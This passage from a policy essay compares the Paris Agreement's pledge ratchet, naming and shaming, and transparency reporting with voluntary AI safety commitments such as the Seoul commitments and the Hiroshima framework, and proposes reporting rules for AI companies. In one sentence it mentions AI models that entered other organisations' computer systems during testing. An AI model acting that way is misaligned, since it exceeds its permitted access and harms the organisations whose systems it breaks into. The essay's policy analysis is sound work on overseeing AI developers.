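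Other experiments suggest that the ratchet can backfire. OECD's *The Paris Agreement at Ten Years* reviews several of them. In one by Gallier and Sturm, players could not contribute less than in the previous round, so they started low to avoid being locked into high contributions later. Contributions then rose, but the low start may have reduced the total by more than the ratchet added. An older experiment by Dorsey found the opposite: contributions were higher when players could revise them only upwards, especially if the group had a clear target to meet. Dorsey's players revised a contribution to the same public good, whereas Gallier and Sturm's rule raised the minimum for later rounds, which is closer to a series of NDCs.

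Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim used a game to test voluntary agreements with and without penalties and peer evaluation. According to the OECD's summary, most players joined the agreements and kept their pledges, but the pledges were so modest that emissions barely fell. This matches the pessimists' prediction of a small delivery gap and a large ambition gap.

The OECD cautions that student games illustrate how cooperation might work but can't predict what governments will do. One student stands in for a government, plays for perhaps an hour and faces no voters or lobbyists. A company has a clearer chain of command than a government, so the single-player assumption may fit it a little better. But players in these games can count each other's chips, while nobody has a comparable count of how much safety work each AI company does.

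### Whether shaming moves the public

Players in laboratory experiments don't answer to a public. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz tested the part of the theory that involves the public with four survey experiments on American adults in 2018 and 2021. In the first, 2,884 people read about a future in which the United States had pledged to cut emissions by 25%. Some read that the government then did nothing, some that it passed laws to cut emissions by 5%, and others that it passed laws to cut them by the full 25%. Half also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

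| What the government did | Approval without shaming | Approval with shaming |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 17% | 16% |
| 5% cut | 64% | 42% |
| 25% cut, as pledged | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism, the government got most of the available approval for delivering 5%, a fifth of what it had promised. Delivering the full 25% added only 9 percentage points. If other countries criticised the government only when it fell short, keeping the pledge in full raised approval by about 30 points. Criticism made little difference when the government had done nothing, presumably because most people already disapproved.

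In the bottom row, foreign countries criticised the United States for doing too little even though it had kept its pledge, and approval hardly changed. This result is less encouraging for anyone who hopes shaming will raise ambition. Every participant read about the same 25% pledge, so the experiment can't show how people would react to a 10% pledge kept in full. Still, a government could reasonably conclude that it is safest to promise less and deliver it.

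Governments can also reduce the loss of approval by how they respond to criticism. When the imagined government apologised for the 5% cut and promised to do more, the loss shrank from 22 points to 8. When it told other countries not to meddle, the loss was still 16 points. It made little difference whether the critics were American allies.

These numbers show how much effect shaming could have if everyone heard about it. Many voters wouldn't, and those who did would also hear about energy prices, jobs and other issues. The questions measured approval of a policy, which may not affect how anyone votes. Criticism also doesn't always help. Efrat and Yair (2022), in *International rankings and public opinion*, told Israelis that the United States had downgraded their country in its ranking of efforts against human trafficking. News of a drop to the second tier had no effect, and news of a drop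 to the third reduced support for anti-trafficking efforts.

Climate experts expect naming and shaming to work in some countries but not others. *Naming and shaming as a strategy for enforcing the Paris Agreement* (Dannenberg, Lumkowsky and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of people who take part in the UN climate process. The sample included more than 800 diplomats and scientists, according to *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act*, a summary from UC San Diego, one author's university. Of the respondents, 77% supported using the Paris Agreement's transparency rules to compare countries' efforts, and 57% expected naming and shaming to substantially affect their own country's climate performance. Those who expected it to work best tended to come from democracies with good institutions, strong public concern about the climate, and ambitious and credible pledges.

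Shaming therefore looks weakest where it is most needed. Emily Carlton, a co-author of the study, still thinks it helps keep the most motivated countries on track, which matters because cutting emissions is hard and changes in energy markets can make it harder. This is plausible, but the survey measures what insiders expect, and people who have spent years on a process may overrate it. The respondents also wanted scientists and neutral bodies such as the UN to do the shaming, although earlier research found that these bodies are bad at it and that campaign groups and the media are better.

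### Which pledges experts believe

In a 2022 study, Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg surveyed 829 climate negotiators and scientists from more than 150 countries. According to the OECD's summary, these experts rated the boldest pledges as also the most credible, especially in Europe. This is the opposite of what we would expect if parties chose easy pledges in order to keep them. The summary also reports that the quality of a country's institutions predicted credibility better than its economic capacity did.

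However, the result depends on who measures ambition. The experts judged it relative to each country's economic strength. When the researchers used an outside calculation of what each country would have to do to limit warming to 1.5°C, more ambitious pledges were *less* credible. One possible reason for the difference is that the same people rated ambition and credibility in the first comparison, so someone with a good opinion of a government could have scored it highly on both. Negotiators were generally more confident than scientists that their own countries would deliver. The survey closed in January 2021, so these were forecasts. The record of NDCs is a better test of whether countries with more ambitious pledges are more likely to deliver.

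The equivalent survey for AI would ask safety researchers and company staff which frontier safety frameworks they expect companies to follow under pressure. Its results would need the same check against an outside measure of ambition, because a company with a good reputation and lenient thresholds could otherwise rank highest.

### When the players are competing companies

Some of these mechanisms could carry over to companies. Taebi and Safari (2017), in *On Effectiveness and Legitimacy of ‘Shaming’ as a Strategy*, argue that the success of the Paris Agreement depends strongly on large multinationals, and that shaming could be a legitimate way to influence them where the law imposes no duty. But a company doesn't answer to voters, so shaming would work only if customers, employees, investors or legislators heard the criticism, believed it and could penalize the company. A firm has less to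 fear from shaming if its customers can't easily switch or its staff don't mind the conduct being criticized.

Competition also makes contributing more expensive. The four players with €10 each could be companies instead of countries. If each euro that a company spent on extra safety testing delayed its product and moved 30 cents of profit to its rivals, contributing a euro would cost it 80 cents instead of 50. The 60-cent reputational penalty that made countries keep their pledges would then be too small. Companies would keep theirs only if the penalty exceeded 80 cents or their rivals delayed as well, so that nobody gained customers from anyone else's caution.

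## Has the Paris ratchet raised ambition?

Governments have now filed three rounds of NDCs, so we can check whether they pledge more each time, as the Paris Agreement expects, or protect their reputations by promising little. Overall, the second round was clearly stronger than the first. The third was no stronger than the second, even though it was the first to follow a global stocktake.

### Three rounds of pledges

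The International Energy Agency (IEA) compared all three rounds of pledges by calculating how fast the world's carbon dioxide emissions from energy would change if countries met them. The figures in the table come from the IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*.

| Pledges | Change in energy emissions per year |
|---|---|
| None (actual trend since 2010) | about +1.1% |
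| First round, 2016 | +0.6% |
| Second round, around the Glasgow conference of 2021 | about −1% |
| Third round, as of March 2026 | +0.4%, or −0.3% with conditional pledges |

Conditional pledges are ones a country will carry out only if it gets something in return, usually foreign finance. Even counting these, the third round of pledges implies slower cuts than the second.

Part of the reversal comes from the US withdrawal from the treaty, which took effect in January 2026 and removed the American targets from the total. The rounds also cover different periods, the second up to 2030 and the third up to 2035. So the weaker total doesn't mean most countries retreated. Developing economies' emissions have been growing by 3.1% a year, while their second-round pledges implied growth of 2.7% and their new ones imply 2.6%. Nigeria used to promise cuts against a forecast of its own growth, and now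 promises emissions 32.2% below their 2018 level by 2035. This is an improvement because the government can no longer meet its target by forecasting high growth.

Projected warming has hardly improved either. Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates how much the world would warm by 2100 if countries carried out their NDCs in full, and how much under current policies. The figures below for 2024 and 2025 are from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), and those for 2026 are from an AFP story in Al-Monitor, *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

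| UNEP report | NDCs in full | Current policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

Projected warming fell by 0.3°C in 2025, but the ratchet could account for only part of the drop. UNEP attributed 0.1°C to changes in its own method and expected the US withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C, leaving a net reduction of about 0.1°C from the new pledges. A year later, the projection was back at the lower end of the 2024 range.

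Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses governments' climate policies, reaches a similar result. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.6°C of warming under countries' 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as a year earlier. Removing the American pledges adds only an estimated 0.06–0.07°C, so the outlook would be poor even if the United States had stayed. Including countries' long-term targets, mostly for net zero, lowers the projection to 2.1°C, so much of the apparent ambition depends on the promises with the latest deadlines.

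According to UNEP's 2026 figures, fully delivering the NDCs would lower warming by only 0.2°C compared with current policies, and warming would still exceed the 2°C limit by 0.6°C. The ambition gap is therefore much larger than the delivery gap. One reason is that many pledges are weak. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the UNEP report, notes that the countries on track for their NDCs have typically set targets much weaker than what current trends would achieve anyway.

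### How a weak round can look like progress

The UNFCCC secretariat adds up the NDCs in a yearly synthesis report. In November 2025, with new pledges from 113 parties, UNFCCC's *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025) projected that global emissions in 2035 would be about 12% below their 2019 level, within a range of 7% to 18%. The 2026 edition covers 154 countries and projects a cut of only 6%, or 9% with conditional targets, according to AFP in Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). Between the two editions, the United States had left and new filings had replaced some of the secretariat's assumptions about missing pledges. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a cut of roughly 60%.

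UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts the cut from the same round at 11–15% by 2035. UNEP measures from 2025, when emissions were higher than in 2019, so the same target looks more ambitious than it would against a 2019 baseline.

The gap can also shrink without stronger pledges. UNEP estimates that emissions in 2035 under the NDCs, including their conditional parts, would exceed the best pathway still available by 16 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases. Against the pathway it used a year earlier, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes. The difference comes entirely from the change of pathway, and Rogelj stresses that it is no sign of progress. Years of delay put the old pathway out of reach, so UNEP adopted a new one in which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C instead of 1.6°C.

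The ratchet's wording is also easy to satisfy. A country on its way to net zero will normally pledge lower emissions for 2035 than for 2030 simply because 2035 comes later. For the 64 parties that had filed by September 2025, UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) projects 2035 emissions 6% below the level of their 2030 targets, which is roughly on a straight line from those targets to net zero. Each new pledge was lower than the last, but as a group these parties were following a path they had already announced. To raise ambition, they would have had to pledge emissions below that line.

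### Late filings and the first stocktake

Countries had to file their third NDCs by about 10 February 2025, nine months before that year's UN climate conference. By the end of September only 64 parties had done so, representing about 30% of global emissions. Another 49 filed in the next six weeks, including China and the EU with its 27 member states, which share one NDC. By 18 November 2026, 167 of the 194 parties that had filed earlier NDCs had filed their third.

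The filing date is early so that the secretariat and other governments have time to study the pledges before they meet. The secretariat had so few to study that it warned its October 2025 report couldn't support wide-ranging global conclusions. Still, 86% of countries eventually filed, even though there was no penalty for being late. The deadline seems to have helped prompt countries to file, but it didn't reliably get them to file on time.

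Governments writing these NDCs could also draw on the first stocktake's global goals, such as tripling renewable energy capacity by 2030, doubling the rate of improvement in energy efficiency and moving away from fossil fuels. The stocktake also encouraged countries to set targets covering their whole economies and all greenhouse gases.

Of the 64 early filers, 88% said the stocktake had informed their NDCs, and 80% explained how. The share with economy-wide targets rose from 81% to 89%, an increase of about five countries. The larger 2026 synthesis also found "positive uptake" of the stocktake, according to an early draft of the COP31 decision, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026).

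These are mostly countries' own accounts, and a government can cite the stocktake in a plan that it would have written anyway. The 2030 targets are a harder test. Countries could have strengthened them at any time after the stocktake, but only 13 had updated theirs by September 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, an article on the 2025 gap report. Those 13 countries produce less than 1% of global emissions. Rogelj adds that, apart from a few trends in renewable energy, the world is not on track for the goals that the stocktake set. The stocktake probably widened what some pledges cover, but there is little sign that it led countries to pledge deeper cuts.

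### How much credit does the treaty deserve?

Even if the ratchet stalled in the third round, the treaty as a whole may have helped. Simon Stiell, who heads the UNFCCC secretariat, argues in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026) that without UN climate cooperation, the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming, compared with around 2.6°C if countries carry out all current pledges. The later COP31 draft from UNFCCC makes a similar but more cautious comparison, attributing the 4°C to "some projections".

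The secretariat makes its most detailed case for the treaty in its November 2025 update. It calculates that, before the Paris Agreement, emissions were heading for 20–48% above their 2019 level by 2035, and that the pledges would instead put them 12% below it. Taken at face value, this is a very large effect for a treaty with no penalties.

However, much depends on the 20–48% range. A footnote in the update explains that UNFCCC uses this range as an illustration and took it from the highest three of a set of standard scenarios, which assume no climate policies or very moderate ones. Past growth gives a rough check. The Desdemona Despair reprint puts emissions growth at 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8% a year since. The table extends each rate from 2019 to 2035 and compares the results with both ends of the range.

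| Growth per year, 2019–2035 | Emissions in 2035 compared with 2019 |
|---|---|
| 0.8% (rate since 2016) | +14% |
| 1.15% | +20% (low end of the UNFCCC range) |
| 1.7% (rate from 1990 to 2015) | +31% |
| 2.5% | +48% (high end of the UNFCCC range) |

If the pre-treaty trend had continued, emissions would have been well inside the secretariat's range, so its lower half is reasonable. The high end requires faster growth than the average of the previous 25 years. Choosing 48% instead of 31% makes the treaty's effect look 17 percentage points larger, even though no country acts differently.

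Any such comparison also mixes the effect of the treaty with the effects of everything else that has happened since 2015, including the fall in the price of clean energy. According to UNEP's summary, solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels have grown more slowly than analysts predicted ten years ago. Stiell says that more than 90% of new renewable power projects now produce electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels do. A government has good reason to build the cheaper option whether or not it has signed a treaty.

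The IEA's comparison of the three rounds is the best evidence against the ratchet specifically. The biggest improvement came in 2020 and 2021, before the first stocktake, but we would expect it afterwards if review and stocktaking drove ambition. Domestic politics is a likelier explanation for at least part of this pattern. Under the same treaty rules, the United States pledged deep cuts in April 2021, made a further pledge in December 2024 and began to withdraw a month later, after a change of president.

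NDCs may also follow national policy more than they lead it. The secretariat's October 2025 report found that governments had announced domestic plans, such as for renewable energy, that together went well beyond the corresponding targets in their NDCs. These NDCs were partly a cautious record of decisions made elsewhere.

But the treaty and cheap technology could both be part of the explanation. Subsidies paid for much of the early solar power that brought prices down, and UNEP finds evidence that climate policies affect emissions. The treaty may have helped governments to adopt such policies or to defend them at home. If the starting point really was 4°C, current policies have already lowered projected warming to 2.8°C, and only the last 0.2°C of the claimed improvement depends on pledges that countries have yet to carry out.

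The growth rate of emissions has roughly halved since 2015, and the treaty probably deserves some of the credit. Its share is hard to measure because nearly every country joined at about the same time, leaving no comparable group outside it. Emissions have still not clearly started to fall. In the past decade 63 countries cut theirs by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion, and fossil-fuel emissions rose by a further 0.4–1.1% in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The case for the ratchet itself is weaker, because countries have had two chances to raise their collective ambition and have clearly done so only once.

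### Have AI pledges ratcheted?

AI pledges can't be added up in tonnes as emissions pledges can, so any comparison has to rely on their wording. The table compares the three that deal with severe risks.

| | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | White House accord (September 2026) | Paris Call (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Severe risks, with each company defining its own thresholds | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, plus incident reporting and whistleblowing |
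| Precision | Each company publishes thresholds and explains them | Names the internal team, outside auditor and board committee that each company needs, but no thresholds | A future common framework, with many qualifications |
| Deadlines | February 2025 | None at signing; December 2026 and January 2027 added later | None |
| Consequence for a dangerous model | The company must not develop or deploy it if safeguards can't bring the risk below the threshold | The board committee makes sure that the company acts on problems | None stated |
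| Penalty for breaking the pledge | None | None | None |

The most important difference is in the fourth row, where the two 2026 texts are weaker than the Seoul pledge. Neither repeats the promise to stop or requires a threshold that could trigger it.

The accord made outside checks stricter by requiring an auditor, but the Paris Call loosened them again six weeks later. The accord's publication requirements were weaker than Seoul's, and the Paris Call strengthened them again. The number of companies fell from 16 at the Seoul launch to six for the accord, then rose to nine for the Paris Call.

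Going by their reported terms, the 2026 pledges add to the Seoul commitments instead of replacing them. Neither cancels the promise to stop, so Anthropic and OpenAI, which signed all three texts, have now made more promises in total. An auditor is also a substantial addition. But the promise to stop is the strongest of these commitments, and it could still fall out of use, since no company has had to confirm after February 2025 that its promise stands.

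A new NDC covers the same subject as the one before it, and the same secretariat records both. The three AI texts had different sponsors, signatories and subjects, so each could be presented as a step forward without anyone comparing it with the last. They have broadened what companies promise, but so far they have not worked as a ratchet.

### What an AI ratchet would need

A ratchet for AI would need a baseline, a renewal date and a rule against backsliding, and the climate record suggests how to design each.

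The baseline should record what a company does as well as what it promises. Suppose a company tests how often its model helps a novice through a dangerous step in making a biological weapon. It sets its limit at 20% of attempts, and its current model succeeds in 5%. If the company lowers the limit to 10% the next year, it appears to have halved the risk it will accept, but it hasn't changed its model and may not need to. The old limit was like an NDC set well above what a country would emit anyway. If both the limit and the test result were on record, anyone could see how far apart they were.

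The test results would also have to stay comparable between rounds. AI companies will need to replace their tests as models improve, and an easier test could lower the 5% without making the model any safer. UNEP had a similar problem when it changed its methods and benchmark, so it published how much of the improvement came from the new method and also calculated the gap against the old pathway. An AI evaluator could likewise run the old and new tests side by side for one round.

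Five years between pledges would be too long for AI companies. Only 28 months passed between Seoul and the White House accord, and by then companies had to deal with models that had entered other organisations' systems during tests. A yearly deadline would be better, and it should be the same for every company so that none has to wait for the others to move first. Some companies would miss it, as most governments missed theirs in 2025, but a public list of who had filed would at least show which ones. Filings should be due some months before any summit meant to discuss them.

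The rule against backsliding is the most difficult part. The Paris Agreement's version is weak because countries can often satisfy it by setting a later target year and because nobody can reject a pledge. An AI version could be more specific and bar a new framework from raising a risk limit, dropping a test or removing a safeguard that the previous one contained.

But an absolute ban on loosening limits might do harm. Like the players in Gallier and Sturm's experiment, a company that could never loosen a limit would have reason to start with a lenient one. It might also discover that a limit was stricter than the evidence justified. A better rule would let a company loosen a limit if it published the old and new versions together, gave its evidence and got an outside evaluator's agreement first. The Seoul commitments already include openness about such changes, so the main addition would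 be the evaluator's power to refuse. Even this rule would not bind a company that withdrew from the commitments, as the United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement.

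## Could the Paris transparency rules serve as a template for AI reporting?

Under the Paris Agreement's enhanced transparency framework, countries already keep the kind of record that an AI ratchet would need. An AI company could copy the framework's table for tracking a pledge almost immediately. But a country's table draws on an emissions inventory that every government compiles by much the same method, and AI companies have no equivalent inventory.

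### What countries report

Governments adopted the detailed rules at Katowice in December 2018, in decision 18/CMA.1. The least developed countries and small island states may choose whether to report.

Countries compile their emissions inventories under strict common rules. They follow guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, and report the same seven gases and five sectors for every year since 1990. They also convert every gas into carbon dioxide equivalent at the same rates, so a tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide in every inventory. A country that changes its method must recalculate the earlier years so that the change doesn't create a false trend.

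A country must enter a code that explains why a figure is missing rather than leave the cell blank. It enters "NO" if the activity doesn't occur there, for example, "NE" if it hasn't estimated the emissions, or "C" if the figure is confidential.

The rules for tracking an NDC are much looser. Each country picks its own indicators, which can be qualitative and don't have to measure emissions. The decision's examples include hectares of reforestation and the share of renewable energy. For each indicator, the country gives a starting value and the latest value, explains its method and enters the results in a common table. In the first report that covers the NDC's final year, it must also assess whether it met the target.

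Developing countries that lack the capacity to follow some of the rules can report less, for instance on three gases instead of seven. Each country decides for itself whether it needs this flexibility. It has to name the rule, explain why it can't follow it and estimate when its reporting will improve, but the reviewers may not question its decision.

### One report from table to questions

For example, the first biennial transparency report from Türkiye, which hosted COP31, gives a 2030 target of 41% below "business as usual", a projection of emissions without the planned policies. The target limits 2030 emissions to 695 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The figures below come from the progress table in Türkiye's *Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (2026), the slides it prepared for other governments.

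| Indicator | 2012 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net emissions (million tonnes) | 413 | 472 | 524 | 502 | 695 |

Türkiye could raise its emissions 38% above their 2022 level and still meet its target. The table is useful because it lets anyone work this out from a single row.

The table also has faults. Türkiye labels the indicator as a reduction from business as usual, although the figures are total net emissions. A note beside the row gives 2020 emissions as 553 million tonnes, 81 million more than the row does. Leaving out the carbon that forests and other land absorbed can't fully explain the difference, because it would raise the row's figure only to 530 million.

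Türkiye claimed flexibility on estimating how much each policy reduces emissions, on projecting emissions at least 15 years ahead, and on how detailed its projections had to be. It cited shortages of expertise, money and modelling tools, and gave itself until 2028 to improve. Türkiye had a GDP of $906 billion in 2022, so the countries that use this flexibility aren't all very poor.

A team of experts then reviewed the report in Ankara from 3 to 7 March 2025, according to the UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report*. Governments and international organisations nominate the experts, and the secretariat chooses each team. Each team has one lead reviewer from a developed country and one from a developing country, and it can't review the same country twice in a row. The team makes a "recommendation" when a country has fallen short of a binding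 rule and an "encouragement" when it has fallen short of a non-binding one. The country can comment on the draft before the secretariat publishes the final report.

The reviewers may not judge whether an NDC is adequate, whether its indicators are appropriate, or whether the country's policies go far enough. The team in Ankara could therefore point out mistakes in the inventory but not object to the limit of 695 million tonnes.

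The next step was the question session. UNFCCC's *A compilation of questions to – and answers by – Türkiye* (2026) contains seven written questions, which five countries and the EU submitted that April. Japan asked why Türkiye had entered "NE" (not estimated) for the emissions reductions expected from its policies. Türkiye replied that the policies overlap, so separate estimates would risk counting the same reductions twice.

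The EU's question about what Türkiye had done in response to the reviewers' recommendations drew the most useful answer. Türkiye went through the recommendations one by one. It had corrected an error in its nitrous oxide figures, added two people to its inventory team and begun work on using data from individual plants to estimate emissions from lime production. It also admitted that it had no plans yet for a more detailed method of estimating methane from part of the energy sector. An AI company that had to answer a reviewer's findings this specifically in public would tell outsiders much more than most pledges now require.

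None of the seven questions addressed why the target was higher than current emissions. Some were also out of date. New Zealand asked about a climate law that the report had described as a draft, but the law had been in force since July 2025. At the June 2026 session, the newest emissions figures in Türkiye's table were for 2022.

If Türkiye had never filed a report, a compliance committee of 12 experts would have taken up the case without waiting for a complaint. The committee can talk to the government, recommend an action plan and publish a finding that the report is missing, but it can't impose penalties. It can examine a report's contents only if the country agrees and the report has significant and persistent inconsistencies with the rules.

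### How many countries took part

About seven in ten parties, 140 in all, had filed their first reports by November 2026, according to the UNFCCC's COP31 draft. That is a respectable turnout for a system without penalties, but many parties missed the deadline at the end of 2024. In *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC*, Pingault and Martius (2025) counted 105 reports by 27 February 2025, and the 90 parties that had not reported were all developing countries. Only 35 more reports arrived over the next 21 months. Some of the countries that did not report are small islands or among the least developed, so they were free not to.

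Review has also fallen behind reporting. In November, with the second reports due within weeks, 28 of the first reports still needed an expert review and 60 still needed a question session. A record 37 countries presented their reports at one set of UN meetings in Germany, according to Holder's BusinessGreen article *UNFCCC*. These meetings take place twice a year, so even at that rate 140 reports would take almost two years, by which time the next ones would be due.

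### Does review raise ambition?

There is little direct evidence so far on whether the Paris transparency rules work, because most countries have been through the process at most once. Many developed countries told the secretariat that the framework encourages more ambitious climate action, according to a summary of their views by UNFCCC (2025). But governments have an interest in saying that a process they designed and paid for is working.

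Türkiye's record is less encouraging. It has since pledged to limit its emissions to 643 million tonnes in 2035, which is below its 2030 limit and so formally satisfies the ratchet. But the research centre CGS (2026), which assesses countries' climate targets, calculates that the new limit would allow emissions to rise by 31% from 2023. Climate Action Tracker finds that both targets would lead to emissions well above those expected under Türkiye's current policies.

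Climate Action Tracker also criticises Türkiye for not explaining how it constructed its business-as-usual projection, the estimate of emissions without its policies against which it defines its cuts. Türkiye's earlier limit of 695 million tonnes for 2030, set at 41% below business as usual, implies a projection of about 1,180 million tonnes. The new pledge implies a projection of only 1,109 million tonnes for 2035. Because the new projection is lower despite covering a later year, the old one was probably too high, which made the promised cut look larger than it was.

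The process seems to have improved Türkiye's figures without changing its ambition, which is roughly what the rules allow. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, students who graded one another's pledges set higher targets, but the Paris Agreement's reviewers are not allowed to grade anything. If review does raise ambition, it probably does so through outsiders such as Climate Action Tracker, who can use the published figures to make the judgements that official reviewers can't.

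The rules could still change, since governments must review them by 2028. C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026) recommends paying more attention to whether countries achieve their NDCs and suggests linking the reports more closely to the global stocktake. If governments can't agree, the current rules stay in force.

### How AI companies report now

The closest AI equivalent is the Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD runs for the G7. Organisations answer a common set of questions about how they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, and the OECD publishes the answers. The framework launched on 7 February 2025 and received 25 reports in its first round, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI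 among those that agreed in advance to take part.

A second, simpler version followed in May 2026, with separate questions for companies that build models and companies that only use them. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it, including Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the list in OECD (2026). The list also includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school, but not Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. These four could still file without having promised to. Even so, the framework has grown mostly by adding organisations whose AI poses little risk of severe harm. For the purposes of the Seoul commitments, reports from these four would be more useful than reports from dozens of smaller firms.

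Asking every company the same questions is an improvement on the frontier safety frameworks, which each company writes in its own way. *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025) reports a discussion of the early frameworks at the Paris AI Action Summit. Lisa Soder of the policy group Interface complained that they were full of phrases such as "we may decide". Sara Hooker of Cohere said her company had concentrated on privacy, security and the effects of using many languages, while others had written about long-term risks. She welcomed the Hiroshima framework because it standardises some of the questions.

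But standard questions don't guarantee comparable answers, since two companies can give the same answer after very different amounts of testing. UDLAP, a Mexican university, lists recommendations for future rounds, including more structured guidance and a clearer distinction between what organisations already do and what they intend to do. Nobody checks the answers either, and CADE notes that the OECD does not endorse or certify the organisations it lists.

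Test results are more likely to appear in system cards, the documents that companies publish with a new model to describe its abilities and risks, or in separate company risk reports. Each company chooses its own tests and publishes on its own schedule, so the results are hard to compare. Companies answer common questions in their Hiroshima reports, but those reports don't provide common measurements either.

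### A Seoul commitment as a table row

The Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model could also be reported in such a table. The company in the earlier example limits how often its model may help a novice through a dangerous step in making a biological weapon. To test this, it recruits people without relevant training and gives them a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. Some use the model with its safeguards on, and the rest use only a search engine. The table compares Türkiye's entries with the company's, whose figures are invented.

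| Cell | Türkiye | AI company | Can a company fill it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | At most 695 million tonnes in 2030 | At most 20% of attempts succeed with the model's help | Yes, if it states its threshold as a number |
| Indicator | Net emissions | Share of attempts that succeed | Yes |
| Baseline | Business as usual in 2030, about 1,180 million tonnes | 3% with a search engine only | Only if it tested a comparison group |
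| Latest value | 502 million tonnes in 2022 | 5% with the newest model | Yes, if it ran the test and is willing to publish the result |
| Method | IPCC guidelines | Type of task, number of people, time allowed | Partly, because some details could help an attacker |
| Reviewer | Expert team chosen by the UN secretariat | — | Not under the Seoul commitments, which make outside assessment optional |

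A company that has done the testing could fill in most of this row today, without a new treaty or scientific discovery. The signatories of the White House accord could also name a reviewer once they have hired their auditors.

The company's baseline needs as much scrutiny as Türkiye's. In the example, the model raises the success rate from 3% to 5%. If the company had filled the comparison group with biology graduates, the baseline might have been 5%, and the model would have seemed to make no difference. A badly chosen comparison group can make a company's record look better than it is, just as an inflated projection of emissions can for a country.

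#### What secrecy prevents

Some secrecy is justified, and the Seoul text allows for it. A full description of the task could show an attacker which steps are difficult and how to get past them.

The Paris Agreement's rules already deal with a milder version of this problem. A country can mark a figure "C" (confidential) in its tables and show reviewers confidential information, which they must keep secret even after the review ends. A company could likewise mark its method "C" and let an evaluator see the details.

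But a confidential figure in a climate report usually covers a small part of the economy, such as one factory, and the national total remains public. In the AI row, the company might want to hide the latest value, and the rest of the row is nearly useless without it. A sensible compromise would let the company keep the method secret but require it to disclose the result. If an exact figure might show attackers which model would help them most, the company could publish a range, such as "below half the limit", and have the evaluator confirm it.

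The codes would be useful even without an evaluator. If a system card today contains no result for biological weapons, a reader may be unable to tell whether the company skipped the test or withheld the result. With the codes, the company would have to enter "NE" in the first case and "C" in the second. It could lie, but a false entry is more serious than an omission, and employees would know about it.

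#### What the lack of a common unit prevents

Companies could use different units in this row. A country may track its NDC in hectares of forest, and a company could likewise track its progress with its own test. But under the rule on recalculation, a company that introduced a harder test would also have to run it on its older models, which is possible as long as it has kept them.

Comparing companies is harder. Suppose a second company also reports 5%, but it gave people a week for the task instead of a day. Its model may well be less dangerous than the first company's, because people had seven times as long and succeeded no more often. But its task may instead have been harder, and readers can't tell which from the two percentages.

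Countries avoid this problem because they all keep an emissions inventory alongside whatever indicators they choose. The nearest equivalent for AI companies would be a shared list of tests that each company runs in addition to its own. An AI stocktake would need the same list. It would be much smaller than an emissions inventory and would leave out risks for which nobody has a good test, but it would let readers compare companies' models on at least some dangerous abilities.

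The Paris reporting system took a long time to build. Governments agreed on the rules in 2018, three years after the treaty, and adopted common reporting tables in 2021. The UNFCCC secretariat finished the reporting software only in 2024, the year the first reports were due. C2ES notes that the late software hampered the first round, and that countries found some paragraphs of the rules ambiguous or even contradictory. A handful of AI companies should be able to agree faster than almost 200 governments, particularly if they start with a short list of items to report and expect to revise it.

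### Rules that AI companies should not copy

The ban on reviewers judging indicators would do more harm in AI than it does in climate policy. A country's emissions inventory still shows how much it emits, whatever indicator it chooses. An AI company has only its tests, and an easy or badly designed test could make a dangerous model look safe. Even if companies refused to let reviewers criticise their thresholds, they should let reviewers judge whether a test could detect the danger it is meant to measure.

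AI reporting rules also need to limit flexibility more tightly than the Paris rules do. It makes sense to ask less of small developers with weak models, and simpler reporting might persuade more of them to take part. But a company that spends billions of dollars on training models can't plausibly argue that it lacks the capacity to report on them. Eligibility for reduced reporting should therefore depend on a published criterion, such as the cost of training a company's largest model, and reviewers should be able to check that the company meets it.

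The timetable would also have to be much shorter. The Paris Agreement's rules allow up to 12 months for an expert review, and Türkiye's question session came 15 months after its review week. An AI company can release several models in that time. The company should update its row with each major release, and the reviewer should finish within weeks, or the review will describe a model that most customers have stopped using.

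The Paris compliance committee's automatic response to a missing report is worth keeping for AI reporting, even without penalties. That response depends on a fixed deadline, which the Hiroshima framework lacks. The OECD invites organisations to update their reports every year but accepts them at any time, so a company that stops reporting is never officially late.

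## Did companies keep their net-zero pledges?

It is too early to tell for most companies, because the great majority of net-zero pledges are due in 2050. The best evidence of what happens at a deadline comes from earlier corporate emissions targets that ended in 2020. Most companies reported meeting those targets, but nearly a third never reported a result, which very few people noticed.

### The targets that ended in 2020

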